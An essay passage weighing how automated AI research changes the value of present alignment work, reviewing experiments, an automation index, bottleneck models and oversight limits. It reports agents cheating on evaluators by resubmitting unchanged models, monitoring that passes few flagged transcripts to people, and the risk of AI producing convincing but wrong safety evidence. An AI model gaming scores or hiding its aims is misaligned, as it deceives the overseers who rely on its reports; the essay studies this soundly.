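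One commenter agreed that today's work could have this kind of leverage but doubted that expertise in a particular problem would provide it. The commenter thought that AI systems won't need expert supervisors for long, and that the real constraint will be that developers can't safely use their most powerful models. The commenter therefore favoured scalable oversight, methods for supervising AI on work that people can't easily check. Better oversight would also help with everyone's research problems.

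A reply questioned whether oversight could let developers use stronger models "for the same chance of catastrophe", because nobody can measure that chance. Experts' estimates of the overall risk run from 0.0001% to 99%, and narrowing that range would take the fundamental research that the commenter had ranked lower. The answer was that a safety team can be equally worried about two deployment plans without a number for either. The two sides disagreed about which present work would multiply later work, but neither defended the additive model.

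The thread also contains a practical list of what to work on before crunch time:

- problems that people must solve before they can safely use AI to speed up research;
- problems that AI will do little to speed up, such as very conceptual work and policy;
- problems that a few years of human work could turn into ones that AI can speed up.

The list leaves out work that AI could soon do equally well without any preparation, which is where the additive model is most convincing.

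Even someone who accepts the additive model should rarely apply the full discount, because the surge may not come in time. If it has a 50% chance of arriving before the deadline, the expected value of a researcher-year today falls by half, and if it has a 90% chance, the value falls to a tenth. Most of the remaining value comes from scenarios without a surge, so a researcher who holds this view should plan for those.

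Present work could also determine whether anyone can rely on automated research. In the 5% case, the surge removes 40% of the risk if its results are trustworthy, and perhaps none if they aren't. If another 3,000 researcher-years of work on oversight raised the chance of trustworthy results by 5 percentage points, each researcher-year would remove about 7 millionths of the risk, compared with about 0.015 millionths if it only added to a stock of three million researcher-years. The 5 points are invented, but the first estimate would still be larger unless they were more than 400 times too high.

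### Ten failures with a score

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the best evidence that AI can already do some alignment research. It covers ten kinds of model misbehavior, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs) and compliance with jailbreaks. For each one, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes, and received a score from a separate evaluator. The score combined three to five public benchmarks, and a method failed if it significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

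The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. For every failure, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they did better than the baseline in nearly all simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest. The people couldn't revise their proposals after seeing a result, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so lucky scores bias it upwards.

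An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 for a researcher. If an hour of each were worth the same, the price difference alone would allow about five doublings of effort on the same budget, excluding the cost of the computing used for training.

The experiment provides less evidence about the effect of further doublings, because every main run used five agents. If 150 attempts scored like independent draws from a bell curve, the best would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. A thousand times as many attempts would raise that to only about 4.5. The real agents did better than independent draws to the extent that they learned from each other. Without the forum where they shared results, the agents achieved 17% of the possible improvement on sycophancy, down from 23%, although each version ran only once.

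The agents also explored a narrow range of ideas. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power seeking, 95% trained it on preferences between pairs of responses. A thousand times as many agents might mostly try variations on the same method. The researchers could make the agents more original by rejecting familiar proposals. In the simulated conversations, the resulting method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

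Chen and colleagues gave 30 runs a human proposal as a starting point and let another 30 choose their own direction, and the two groups performed about equally well. This seems to count against the multiplicative model, but people had already chosen the failures and built the benchmarks, and without those the agents would have had nothing to improve. Chen and colleagues suggest that people design the tests, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find. In that arrangement, a human researcher who turns a vague danger into a good test could make a great deal of automated work possible.

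### Two questions without one

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions with no score to improve. They obtained two submissions to the NeurIPS conference that were not yet public. For each paper, they gave an agent the central research question, six days, $3,000 in credits for running models, further credits for experiments, and web access. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

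The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors firmly rejected both papers, which scored 2 and 1 on a six-point scale. The agents proposed hypotheses close to the authors' own but dismissed them based on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours. When AI reviewers pointed out weaknesses, many of which the authors later raised too, the agents added caveats instead of changing the design.

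Both runs ended with less than half of the $3,000 spent, even though the agents could see their remaining budget and had instructions to use it. This is the most informative detail for the returns curve, because a larger budget would presumably have gone unspent too. Extra resources had almost no marginal value on these questions because the agents lacked the judgement to use what they had.

This evidence is thin, since it covers only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the question in their own way. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one test, but stronger models are already available. The results show that automated effort in mid-2026 can fail to add to the stock, but not how long that will remain true.

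Together, the two experiments suggest that a surge might be very uneven. If half the risk came from failures that people can score, and only work on those failures grew a thousandfold (about ten doublings), the surge would remove 20 to 33% of the total risk instead of 40 to 65%. More agents of the same kind would not reduce the other half.

### How much research Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude performs. The index uses Epoch AI's six-level scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the fifth level, "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Raj, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90%. It wasn't fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

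The index measures who does the work, not how much gets done or what it achieves. If Claude completely took over 26% of a fixed workload, and people spent the saved time on more of the other tasks, total output would rise by about a third, which is less than half a doubling. The true effect could be smaller, because supervision takes time, or much larger if Claude does work that nobody would otherwise have done. Mint notes that Anthropic based the measurements on internal documents, including Slack messages. Such records can show that a model led a task, but they are less useful for judging the value of the result.

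The index also doesn't show how much of the work was safety research. But a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months makes a large jump in automated effort harder to dismiss as a distant possibility.

### How soon a thousandfold increase could come

One way to get there is a feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up the research that makes AI better. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this loop could keep accelerating progress without any growth in staff or computing power. In their model, the answer depends on the product of three quantities:

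- the return to research, which they take to be 1;
- the percentage increase in research effort from a one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of what AI models can do;
- the number of index points gained when algorithms become more efficient, which they estimate at about 6.5 for each unit on a natural logarithmic scale.

The loop sustains itself only if the product exceeds 1, so each index point must add more than 1/6.5, or about 15%, to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate is that each point adds 9%. They base this on a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude had made them four times as productive, and they spread that gain over a rise of 16 index points. They think the fourfold figure is probably too high. On these numbers the loop is not yet self-sustaining, although they think it is getting stronger.

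The conclusion depends heavily on the return to research. The lowest estimate of efficiency growth discussed earlier gives a return of 0.4 and raises the threshold to 38%. The highest gives a return of 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the 9% already exceeds.

Without a self-sustaining loop, companies could still run more copies as they acquire more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. If safety research got a constant share of that capacity, the number of copies would take almost six years to grow a thousandfold. But shares can change much faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had risen 100-fold in six months.

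### Steps in sequence, and computing power

Some experiments can't begin until others have finished. Agents that need half an hour to train and test a model can do at most 96 rounds of work in 48 hours. If a failure appears only after an agent has been working for three days, the same 96 rounds take more than nine months, however many copies of the agent are available. Chen and colleagues expect harder alignment failures to be similarly slow to appear, and worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capabilities because its feedback is slower. Trammell points out that more computing power allows more experiments to run at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each one.

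Computing power can also run short. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out an argument that uses a standard economic formula and treats researchers as a poor substitute for computing power. If computing power is fixed, the formula implies that even an unlimited number of perfect AI researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. Giving both inputs equal weight produces roughly that limit, and a thousand times as many researchers would then speed up progress only tenfold. The formula is an assumption, not a finding about AI research. Alignment research may also need less computing power than training frontier models, and each of Chen and colleagues' main experiments used a single chip.

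### Checking by people

As long as people have to do part of the work, that part limits the whole. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* derives the limit on research capacity when computing power is unlimited:

maximum capacity = L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

where L is human labour, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ, which is between 0 and 1, measures how well extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. If σ is close to 0 and people must do 10% of the tasks, research can grow at most tenfold. If σ is 0.5, it can grow a hundredfold. A thousandfold increase requires the human share to fall to 0.1% in the first case and to about 3% in the second.

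Anthropic has already met a version of this limit. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review became the constraint as Claude wrote more of the company's code. People can also review little of what its agents do. Mint reports that the company's monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, to a person.

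Human checks matter because the agents sometimes cheat. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods they reported came from these attempts. At the same rate, a thousand times as many attempts would include 39,000 cases of cheating, and these agents made little effort to avoid detection.

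### Errors that copies share

The most serious doubt about automated alignment research is that it could produce convincing results that are wrong. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that this could happen even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage anything. The paper considers a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps show that the next is safe, and people gradually hand over more of the research. At each stage, somebody has to combine the evidence to estimate the chance that the next system is secretly pursuing its own aims.

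That estimate depends on judgements that people make badly, such as how far an experiment on a weak model applies to a stronger one. Training agents on human approval teaches them to produce work that looks right, so the remaining mistakes will be ones reviewers tend to miss. Later experiments expose such mistakes in most sciences, but in alignment they might come to light only after someone has deployed a dangerous system.

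Shared errors also reduce the benefit of doing more research. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that all suggest a new model is safe but rest on the same assumption about how models behave. If each paper had an even chance of missing a dangerous model, and their errors were independent, all ten would miss it about one time in a thousand. But if there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, and all the papers fail when it is, they would all miss the danger about 10% of the time. Adding ten thousand papers with the same assumption would not reduce the risk below 10%.

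Human researchers share assumptions too, but copies of one model have the same weights and training data. Trammell thinks AI teams, though much less varied than human ones at present, could eventually become more varied because developers can train copies differently. If he is right, the parallel-work discount partly depends on whether developers choose to pay for that variety.

A misleading result can increase risk, because people may deploy a system they would otherwise have held back. If relying on flawed automated research doubled the risk, and each doubling of research cut it by 5%, a surge worth ten doublings would reduce expected risk only if the chance of a misleading result was below 29%. If each doubling cut risk by 10%, that chance would have to be below 39%.

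Researchers can start estimating that chance before any surge. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents research problems that people solved too recently for the answers to be in the agents' training data. They also suggest hiding errors in a body of research and measuring how many get past AI-assisted reviewers.
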